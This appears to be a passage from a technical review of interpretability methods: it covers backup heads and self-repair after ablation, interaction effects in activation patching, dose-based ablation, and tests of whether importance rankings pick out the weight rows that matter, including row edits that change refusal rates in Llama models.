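| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from another input or position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random draw with matching mean and variance | 0.699 | 0.963 |

These figures don't show that the four conditional rankings agree, since two rankings can separate the backups equally well but order the heads differently.

Several controls address other explanations for the result. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the team chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, overall change to the output, and depth. Using these sets as $P$ gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the backups don't appear after any damage of the same size. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but the method still reached an AUC of 0.909 when it ranked only heads from those layers. Fixing the normalisation between layers at its usual scale raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling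 doesn't explain the result.

The labels favour methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues defined the backups by what happened after removing them. The researchers therefore built a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little directly. Three of these were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation found the five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

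Researchers can also find likely backups without removing anything. The proof above doesn't rule this out, because it covers only measurements of a single unit, not comparisons between units. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength rises and falls with that of the name movers identified the documented backups with an AUC of 0.93. But removing the eight heads chosen this way matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing those chosen by conditional co-ablation did.

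To test whether the selected heads compensate for missing name movers, the team removed the name movers and held the top eight selected heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond. Holding these heads fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four roles of heads in GPT-2 small, the team held each head fixed in turn to measure how much of the repair it carried. The score's average Spearman correlation with this measure was only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of the 12 tests. In eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, the team used repeated sequences of tokens and removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads chosen by the score. Removing those ten did between 1.9 and 22 times as much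 additional damage as removing ten random heads. Removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation also did more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, and the conditional score's choices did more damage than these in only five. One attribution method applied to the intact models did slightly better on average. These results show that the score finds important heads in other models, but without known backups they can't show that it finds backups better than simpler methods do.

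The method also depends on which heads it starts with. Starting with one of the three name movers worked as well as starting with all three, but adding four unrelated heads to the starting set lowered the AUC to 0.74.

### Interactions inside ordinary patching scores

Interactions affect importance scores even when a researcher patches one unit at a time, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove. Let $Y(N,C)$ be the behaviour when the rest of the network processes the normal prompt $N$ but the unit has its activation from the contrasting prompt $C$. Then

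$$\underbrace{Y(N,N)-Y(N,C)}_{\text{usual score}}=\underbrace{Y(C,N)-Y(C,C)}_{\text{own effect}}+\text{interaction}$$

The usual score and the own effect correspond to the two directions of patching that Heimersheim and Nanda compared. The own effect is measured in the contrasting run, where the rest of the network lacks the information needed for the task.

If the contrasting activations are 0, each unit in $\max(a,b)$ has an own effect of 1, an interaction of -1 and a usual score of 0. Each unit in $ab$ has an own effect of 0, an interaction of 1 and a usual score of 1. A negative interaction suggests that other units can replace this one, and a positive interaction suggests that it depends on them. This sign is the reverse of that in the previous formula, where redundancy produced extra joint damage. The two directions can pick out different units because of the interaction.

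The effect on rankings can be large. Among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, name mover 9.9 has the largest own effect on IOI, at 2.575, but an interaction of -2.281 reduces its usual score to 0.294, which ranks 12th. Across all heads, the rankings by own effect and by usual score had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 when the contrasting sentences contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15.

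How much the rankings differ depends on the contrasting prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. For subject-verb agreement, where a single word changed between singular and plural, it was 0.996. They prove that the interaction equals

$$\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the unit's output, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ the average curvature of the later computation. Similar prompts make both changes small, and a linear computation has no curvature. Interactions were also practically absent in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from written programs, which researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. A method can therefore do well on these tests and still fail on a trained network.

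Ranking heads by own effect alone can leave out heads that affect the output almost entirely through other heads. Nine such heads help GPT-2 small detect the repeated name. The usual score places all nine in the top 26, while ranking by own effect places only one there. Choosing prompts to reduce interactions can cause similar omissions. With swapped names, the usual score leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, because both versions of the sentence contain a repeated name in the same place.

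Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the eight "backups" are not all backups in the same sense. Four of them resemble name movers and have negative interactions with the rest of the network. Removing the name movers hardly changed the scores of three of these four. Other heads on the list did respond, with head 10.2 rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and head 11.2 switching from harming the task (-0.36) to helping it (0.24). This may partly explain why only four of the eight appeared at the top of the conditional ranking, although the two studies used different replacement values.

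A group of heads can also help in one condition and hurt in another, so a single rank can't describe its importance. Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost when only the 26 heads of the published circuit were patched. Patching the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was working, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was disabled.

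### What single patches leave undetermined

In the $\max(a,b)$ example, a researcher who ablates one unit at a time sees an output of 1 from the intact network and after each ablation. A network that always outputs 1, whatever its units do, would give the same results. The researcher can tell the two networks apart only by ablating both units at once.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out how far this problem extends. Suppose head A feeds head B, and one number summarises each head's output. If B normally responds in a straight line, $b=ma+c$, then patching A moves the network along that line. Patching B moves it along another line, on which $a$ keeps its normal value $a_0$. The term

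$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero on both lines, so a researcher can add any multiple of it to an explanation without changing what the explanation predicts for single patches. Cubic polynomials in two variables have 10 free coefficients, and the two lines determine only 7 independent combinations of them. The remaining 30% of the possibilities are invisible. With five heads, single patches fix 16 of 56 and leave 71% undetermined.

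These proofs apply to idealised connections, and real networks deviate from the lines. In all 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, patching one place at a time gave some evidence of such terms, but it was usually weak. In 171 of these runs, the interaction predicted from the connection gave a mean-square signal more than ten times as large when the researchers patched both places at once.

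An interaction that single patches can't detect may still be small. Kadu and colleagues measure the interaction between two heads directly by comparing four conditions: neither head changed, both changed, and each changed while the other keeps its normal output. They tested pairs in the IOI circuit, each made up of a name mover and an earlier head that steers it away from the repeated name. Changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by 2.6% of its typical size in the median run, although the largest change within a run was typically 17%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes for all eight sentence templates.

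This result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because their experiment let every later head respond. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output, which excluded the earlier head's main influence on it, and tested whether the rest of the network adds the two heads' outputs together.

### Costs and uses of the alternatives

The remedies measure different things, and some need far more ablated runs than others. The table gives the number of runs per prompt for GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

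| Method | Runs per prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 144 | Does the model need this head while the others work? |
| Joint ablation of one chosen group | 1 | Does the model need at least part of this group? |
| All single heads and pairs | 10,440 | Which two heads do more damage together than separately? |
| Conditional co-ablation with three heads given | 283 | Which heads matter more once these three are gone? |
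| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 14,400 | How much credit does each head deserve, on average? |
| Exact Shapley values | about $2\times10^{43}$ | The same question |

Joint ablation is the least compute-intensive way to test a suspected group of heads, but the researcher has to know which heads to include. Testing every pair removes that requirement but misses larger groups. For example, if $y=\max(a,b,c)$ and all three units are equally active, removing any two leaves $y$ unchanged.

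A shortcut for Shapley values has the same weakness. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs, because exact values for the 12 heads of one GPT-2 layer already require 4,096 subsets. This approximation works if larger interactions are weak. But it gives each of three interchangeable units a value of $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, when the exact value is one third.

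Random orders avoid this bias but introduce sampling error. If a unit's contribution is 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the rest, averaging over 100 orders leaves a standard error of 0.05. Shapley values also average over networks that are missing, on average, half of their heads, and few of those networks resemble normal operation. They can also rank units low when many of them share an essential function, since each of ten interchangeable units gets only a tenth of the credit.

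Conditional co-ablation takes about twice as long as single ablation. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, scoring 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU. The method is therefore practical for a researcher who plans to disable a few known heads and wants to know what might replace them. The researcher has to find those first heads by another method.

Another option is to remove a whole circuit and repeat the original search. Punzo and colleagues did this for their animacy circuits in four models and found no compact circuit that could replace them. They note that a backup could still be spread over many connections, or appear only with other data or another measure of behaviour. Removing the whole circuit at once can also hide a backup for one of its stages. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers depend on the same earlier heads as the name movers do, so they could not copy the right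 name if those heads were removed too. Removing one stage at a time, and searching again with the other stages intact, could reveal such backups.

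## Competing explanations of self-repair

When a researcher removes a unit and later units make up for part of the lost effect, there are two possible explanations. The later units may have responded to the removal by taking over part of the unit's role. Or they may have already been cancelling part of the unit's effect, so that removing it also ended the cancellation.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit. If a later neuron always subtracts 70% of what the head adds, the two together contribute 0.3, and ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.3. Ablating the head also lowers the logit by 0.3 if the neuron instead contributes nothing while the head is intact and adds 0.7 when the head is ablated. A ranking based on ablation therefore gives the head the same score in both cases. That score equals the head's net contribution to the intact network in the first case but understates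 it in the second, where the head contributes the full 1.0.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

Early studies found self-repair on narrow tasks or after ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in ordinary text after ablating single heads. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data and resample-ablated each head in turn. For each token, they compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect $D$:

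$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta D$$

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several families of models. The repair was incomplete, since ablating these heads still lowered the logit on average. It also varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later units restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the whole loss on others, where ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all these results.

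They worried less about circuits than about exact scores. A few units are so much more important than the rest that even a large proportional error rarely removes them from a circuit, though it can change which borderline units are included. Uneven repair is more likely to change a full ranking.

### Normalization

Some of the heads that showed self-repair were in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention heads and the MLP block run side by side. No later head or neuron could have responded. The cause had to be normalization, the step that divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer,

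$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

If the logit is 10, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by $0.20-0.51=-0.31$. The 2% rescaling therefore offsets almost 40% of the loss.

The size of the effect depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where head 11.2 in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had contributed positively to it. Normalization is therefore another reason zero ablation can produce a different ranking from the other two methods.

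Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization compensates for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. They capped each token's share at 100% because the repair was often larger than the direct effect. An average of 30% could mean that normalization compensates fully on 30% of tokens and does nothing on the others. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect is substantial, and suggest holding $S$ at its normal value during an ablation.

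### Heads and neurons that oppose earlier units

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is the clearest case of a head that works against other components even when nothing has been ablated. It is one of two heads that lower the logit of the correct name on IOI. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that it behaves in much the same way on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". When the team deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

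On IOI the name movers promote "Mary", so heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress "Mary". When the name movers are removed, these two heads have less to suppress. They accounted for 39% of the total change in later heads' contributions. Most of the backup heads instead raise the logit of a name they attend to, but attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal these heads respond to. When the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the right name, most backup heads hardly changed.

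Rushing and Nanda found neurons that also cancel part of an earlier head's effect, and cancel less of it when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last layer's 11,008 neurons often offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Choosing the neuron whose contribution rose most favours neurons that started out negative, so these results may exaggerate how much of the repair comes from neurons cancelling less of the head's effect.

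Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the causes of self-repair together. They zero-ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that copy the right name on IOI, and other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and the rest from normalization. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so a complete loss of suppression could have restored at most that much.

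In Pythia models, the same team also removed the copying heads' output from the input of selected later heads only. Copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they do after a full ablation. Backup heads, which had contributed more after full ablation, hardly changed or contributed slightly less. This difference is evidence against a single explanation for both kinds of head. The copy-suppression heads seem to respond directly to the copying heads' output, while the backup heads seem to respond to some wider change in the network.

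Rushing and Nanda offer a hypothesis that could explain the backups, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and each layer acts to reduce the remaining errors. A backup would then respond whenever a task was left undone, regardless of which head normally did it. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. But induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't cover every kind of head.

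The amount of repair also differs between models. Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect from each of six Pythia models. The three with up to 1.4 billion parameters lost nothing on average, while the three with 2.8 to 12 billion lost 54% to 68% of the removed amount. An importance score from a small model may therefore greatly understate the importance of a similar head in a larger one. They link the trend partly to weaker copy suppression in larger models, but in this experiment only the smallest model gained much when suppression stopped. They also tested only one training run per size.

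### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that later units respond to an earlier unit at a fixed rate that already applies in the intact network. A normal ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, so they varied the earlier unit's signal in steps.

The task is to judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement has a false partner that differs in one fact. The models tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, account for much of the verdict. Swapping the core's activations between the two statements reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

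Let a core neuron have activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its partner. The midpoint is $m=(a+a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta=a'-a$. Any replacement value $v$ can be written as

$$v = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives $m-\Delta/2=a$, the normal activation. Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives $a'$, the partner's activation, and $\lambda=0$ gives the midpoint, which favours neither answer. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the dose:

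$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Doses between -1 and 1 keep the neuron's activation between the two values that the prompts produce. The table shows the doses for a pair with activations 4 and 6.

| Replacement | Dose on the prompt with activation 4 | Dose on the prompt with activation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | -1 | -1 |
| Dataset mean of 5.3 | -0.3 | 0.3 |
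| Zero | 5 | -5 |

Zero ablation removes the difference between the two prompts, as any constant does, but it moves the neuron far outside its natural range. On the first prompt, it exaggerates the original signal. Mean ablation does better here, but not when the contrast between the prompts is small. With activations of 4.9 and 5.1, a dataset mean of 5.3 gives a dose of $2(5-5.3)/0.2=-3$. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

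If resample ablation draws replacements from a balanced set of prompts for the same task, each replacement is about equally likely to come from a prompt with the same answer or the opposite one. A same-answer replacement gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while an opposite-answer replacement gives a dose near -1.

### The affine law

At each dose, the team measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer. They swapped the unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where the core had received the same dose, and recorded how much of the preference for the right answer disappeared. A negative contribution means that the unit opposed the right answer. Within the natural range, they describe the contribution of unit $r$ by a straight line:

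$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures its response to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. One Qwen neuron has an intercept of -1.79 and a slope of -1.16, so its contribution on the line is -2.95 in the intact model, -1.79 at the midpoint and -0.63 after a full swap. It opposes the right answer throughout, but less strongly as the core's signal weakens and reverses.

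Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units from the weights alone, looking for neurons and parts of heads whose output promotes or suppresses words like "true" and "fake". Of 81 such units, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. A unit can pass this test even if a straight line fits it poorly. When true and false statements shared one intercept, the line explained only 7% of the variation for one of the 68. Separate intercepts raised the median share explained to between 82% and 91%, depending on the model.

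The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and -1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and -0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses. A curve through the three original points had about a sixth of the lines' squared error, so the response is smooth but measurably curved. Outside the natural range the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines beyond a dose of -1. The law therefore can't predict the effect of zero ablation at a dose of 5.

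The weights also predict the size of the slope. For each later unit, the researchers measured how closely its input weights align with the vector that the core adds to the residual stream. The Spearman correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This is good evidence that the response depends on existing connections. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. A backup that monitors the core would also need similar connections.

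Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights the team checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda, because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting one does.

Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at -0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at -0.127. Two heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The last head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when 10.7 received the same dose as the core, which suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the core largely through 10.7.

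### Opponents and backups

Either an opponent or a backup can produce a straight line with a negative slope. In the table, an earlier unit contributes 1.0 at full strength, and a later unit responds to it in one of three ways.

| | Standing opponent | Gradual backup | Backup with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later unit's contribution, earlier unit at 100% | -0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| At 90% | -0.63 | 0.07 | 0 |
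| At 50% | -0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| At 0% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Loss from removing the earlier unit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Loss from removing both units | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three explain why the later unit contributes more after an ablation and why the earlier one gets a low score. The opponent and the gradual backup also both follow the affine law and differ only in the intercept. The dormant backup in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is a gradual backup if its primary unit can be partly active, because its contribution $(1-q)b$ then rises linearly as $q$ falls.

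The straight lines are evidence against backup units that switch on at a particular dose, but weaker evidence than they seem, because Ahmad and colleagues fitted averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair, and those doses were spread evenly over the natural range, the average would also form a straight line.

Checking whether the later unit opposes the right answer in the intact network gives a better clue. The strongest counterweights in all four models do oppose it, which is good evidence of standing opposition. But at least six of Llama's 18 counterweights contributed nothing measurable in the intact model, as a backup would. Their effects are tiny, so they matter little to the overall conclusion, but they show that a negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out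 units that become active only after an ablation.

Both mechanisms seem to operate on IOI. Head 10.7 fits the first column of the table, while the eight documented backups, taken together, fit the other columns better. As reported above, removing the backups along with the name movers did more than twice the combined damage of removing each group separately. Pure opponents would have had nothing left to contribute once the name movers were gone. Head 11.2 does some of each, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it changed from harming the task to helping it when the name movers were removed. Describing all of this repair as the release of an existing opposition is therefore misleading, even if every responding head has a negative slope.

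A researcher could distinguish these explanations by weakening the earlier unit in small steps from its normal value, one prompt at a time, and measuring the later unit's effect. An opponent's effect would start below zero. A gradual backup's effect would start at zero and change with the first small step, while that of a backup with a switch would stay at zero and then jump. Removing both units would provide a second check. Cutting only the connection between them, as Gupta and colleagues did, would show whether the later unit takes input directly from the earlier one. None of these studies made all of these measurements on the same units.

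The evidence for the dose account is also narrow. Apart from the ten IOI heads, it comes from one true/false task, and the researchers measured the answer at a single token. They don't know whether the same law holds when a model writes longer text.

### How doses can reorder a ranking

If the data determine how much an ablation weakens a unit, two studies may disagree because they weakened the same units by different amounts. Even within one study, a single replacement value can weaken each unit by a different amount. Suppose ablating a unit lowers the behaviour measure by $s(1-\lambda)$, where $s$ is the loss at the midpoint.

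| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the midpoint, $s$ | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Activation on the test prompt | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Activation on its partner | -1.5 | -0.2 |
| Dose under zero ablation | 0.5 | -0.8 |
| Score under zero ablation | 0.50 | 1.08 |

A ranks first at equal doses, but B ranks first under zero ablation, even though both doses are within the natural range. The partner prompts have doses of -0.5 and 0.8. Including them in the test set returns the average scores to 1.0 and 0.6, so A ranks first again. A balanced test set can therefore correct the ranking if the response is linear. The response probably isn't linear at doses like 5 and -5, so the errors may not cancel.

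Ablation also disturbs real heads by unequal amounts. Under mean ablation on IOI, head 9.6 fell outside its natural range on 40% of sentence pairs, and head 9.9 on only 8%, so the difference between their scores partly reflects how far the ablation pushed each head. Resample ablation adds chance differences, because a small study may draw more replacements from prompts with the same answer for one unit than for another.

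Researchers could avoid this by setting every unit to the midpoint of each pair, or at least report the doses alongside the scores. Both options require every prompt to have a natural partner, which open-ended text often lacks. With more than two possible answers, the dose also depends on which later unit receives the signal. Ahmad and colleagues didn't rank units again at equal doses, so we don't know how much of the disagreement between ablation methods comes from unequal doses.

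## Why a reproducible ranking can still be wrong

Ten analyses of a network can put the same units at the top even if those units don't matter. Random error would scatter the results, so the agreement must have a systematic cause, but that cause need not be the units' importance. For example, ranking units by the size of their weights, like the ranking by position described earlier, gives the same list every time.

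### Removing rows from either end

Eswar and colleagues tested whether stable rankings are causally valid by setting rows of the weight matrices to zero, which silences their outputs on every input. They pooled the rows of all the attention and MLP matrices into one ranking, which has about 1.38 million entries for Llama-3.1-8B. Then they removed the lowest-ranked 30% and measured perplexity on ordinary text. In a separate test they removed the highest-ranked 30%. They summarise a ranking by the gap between the two results:

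$$\text{Gap} = \text{PPL}_{\text{highest removed}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{lowest removed}}$$

A good ranking should have a large positive gap, and a random one should have a gap near zero.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose normal perplexity is 10.6. Mean activation ranks a row by the average size of its output. Wanda, a score designed for pruning, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit for the prediction backwards through the layers. The consensus ranking averages the ranks from LRP and integrated gradients.

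| Ranking | Spearman, 8 vs 128 text samples | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 1 (uses no text) | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

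The three most stable rankings were by far the worst at identifying rows the model can do without. Llama-3.1-8B chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 140,000 is worse than guessing at random. Removing the rows with the smallest weights did more damage than removing random rows.

This would not have been visible from the gap alone, because mean activation has a large positive gap of about 791,000. LRP's gap is six times that of integrated gradients, although removing the rows LRP ranks lowest does much more damage. The gap mostly reflects how badly the model breaks without its top-ranked rows, and differences between completely broken models mean little. The perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows is more informative.

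Mean activation fails because it doesn't measure what later layers do with an output. Suppose one row's output is always 5 and later layers multiply it by 0.1, while another's is always 0.5 and later layers multiply it by 10. Mean activation scores the first row ten times higher, but zeroing the second changes the result ten times as much. Computing the scores on more text can't correct this. When Eswar and colleagues increased the sample from 8 to 128 texts, perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked 30% fell from 123 to 98 for integrated gradients but rose from 197,000 to 360,000 for Wanda.

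Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. Mean activation and Wanda had a Spearman correlation of 0.88, and both failed. Agreement between LRP and integrated gradients was more useful. Removing only the rows that both ranked in their lowest 30% left perplexity almost unchanged at 10.7. Judging by the overlap between the two methods, these were about 20% of all rows. Removing the lowest 20% according to integrated gradients alone raised perplexity to 39.

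The stable rankings worked well for small cuts in Gemma-3-12B. Removing the lowest 10% by mean activation or Wanda left perplexity at its normal value of 19.0, while using integrated gradients raised it to 57 and using LRP raised it to 36. Mean activation and Wanda did much worse than the other two only with larger cuts. The results also depend on how behaviour is measured. After the 30% cut in Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 29% with LRP, 30% with mean activation and 32% when random rows were removed, compared with 67% for the intact model. Only integrated gradients and the consensus ranking did clearly better than random, at 38% and 39%.

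### The right layers or the right rows

A ranking can pass such a test just by favouring the right layers. To check for this, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as a method had chosen, but picked the rows at random.

| Perplexity without lowest 30% | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows, same number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
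| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, same number per layer | 459 | 649 |

Integrated gradients did far better than its control in both models, so it identifies dispensable rows as well as dispensable layers. LRP did worse than its control in both, so its huge advantage over mean activation on this test seems to come from its choice of layers. Eswar and colleagues instead compare both controls with the consensus ranking, and correctly conclude that depth alone doesn't explain that ranking's success. But their comparison doesn't show that LRP orders the rows within a layer well.

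### Different rows, similar refusals

Eswar and colleagues then looked for rows that affect one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They compared the logits of words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those of words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", and used LRP or integrated gradients to estimate how each row affected this difference. They selected rows that promoted compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, and penalised rows that matter for ordinary text. Zeroing the selected rows should make the model refuse harmful requests more often.

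It did. On hateful requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 49% to 82% with LRP's rows and 84% with those from integrated gradients. Mean activation's rows lowered it to 12%. The researchers also compared LRP's rows with three random sets that had the same number of rows in each layer:

| Type of request | Refusals, LRP rows removed | Refusals, random rows removed (average) |
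|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

So LRP chose useful rows for this behaviour, although its ranking of dispensable rows had done worse than its control. But models edited with LRP or integrated gradients also refused 57% to 88% of requests that only look harmful, up from about 30%. The medical and legal edits with LRP removed 10% of all rows and reduced accuracy on school maths problems to zero.

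The two methods' lists of the top 1% of rows shared only 6% to 11% of their members (Jaccard indices of 0.03 to 0.06). Eswar and colleagues therefore claim that a selected set is sufficient, because removing it produces the refusals, and specific, because removing random rows from the same layers doesn't. They explicitly don't claim that it is necessary or unique. The evidence that separate sets work is slightly indirect, because the rows removed in the edits were not exactly those in the compared lists. For hate, LRP's edit removed 2% of the rows and the other method's removed 0.5%. A direct test would leave the shared rows out of both edits and check whether each edit still works.

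They conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", but the same result could occur if compliance requires several steps in a row, because breaking any one of them would stop it. For hateful requests, LRP's rows were concentrated in later layers than those from integrated gradients, so the two edits may have broken different steps. With true backups, removing only one would tend to leave compliance intact, because the other would make up for the loss.

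Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports a similar case in a small transformer trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Xu's ranking picked out four heads in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing four different heads in the first layer lowered it to 25%, while removing random heads in the last two layers had almost no effect. The ranking found heads that matter but missed others that matter just as much. Removing both sets together could help show whether the two sets supply separate parts of the answer or form one chain.

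### An unstable ranking that led to useful edits

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a very unstable ranking can help researchers find an edit that works. Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes start repeating themselves when they write long lists. When asked for all 88 constellations, one model gave "Volans" for every entry from number 48 onwards.

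For six looping outputs from each of two models, the team estimated how zeroing each neuron in one layer would change the probability of the next repeated token. The complete rankings for outputs from the same prompt were almost unrelated, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.056 in the smaller model, E4B, and 0.122 in the larger, 31B. The tops of the rankings agreed a little. The overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged 10% in E4B and 21% in 31B, roughly 10 and 40 times what chance would give in layers of about 10,000 and 21,500 neurons.

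Lazaridis and colleagues used the scores only to suggest candidates. They edited the weights, let the models write complete answers, and kept the edits that reduced looping. They zeroed three neurons in E4B and 1,062 in 31B, edited two neurons in a smaller model, E2B, and disabled three larger blocks, called experts, in 26B. Without changing the edits further, they then tested them with new sampling seeds on four reworded prompts and two new ones. For comparison, they made five random edits to each model, matching the chosen edits in kind, size and layers.

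| Model | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after, of 96 | Comparison with five random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 18 | 2 | Fewer loops than all five |
| 31B | 13 | 3 | Fewer than all five when the model reasons before answering; otherwise almost no loops to prevent |
| E2B | 6 | 1 | Fewer than all five only when the model answers directly |
| 26B | 9 | 6 | Within the range of the random edits |

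The evidence is strongest for the edit to E4B, even though E4B had the less stable ranking. But all the loops occurred on the four reworded prompts, so we can't tell from this test whether the edits prevent loops on unfamiliar tasks. When the team accounted for differences between prompts, the 95% interval for the overall reduction was 1.8 to 18 percentage points, and the interval for each model separately included zero.

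Testing on new data was essential. Reversing the sign of a single neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers used to choose the edit, but it only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4 on the held-out prompts.

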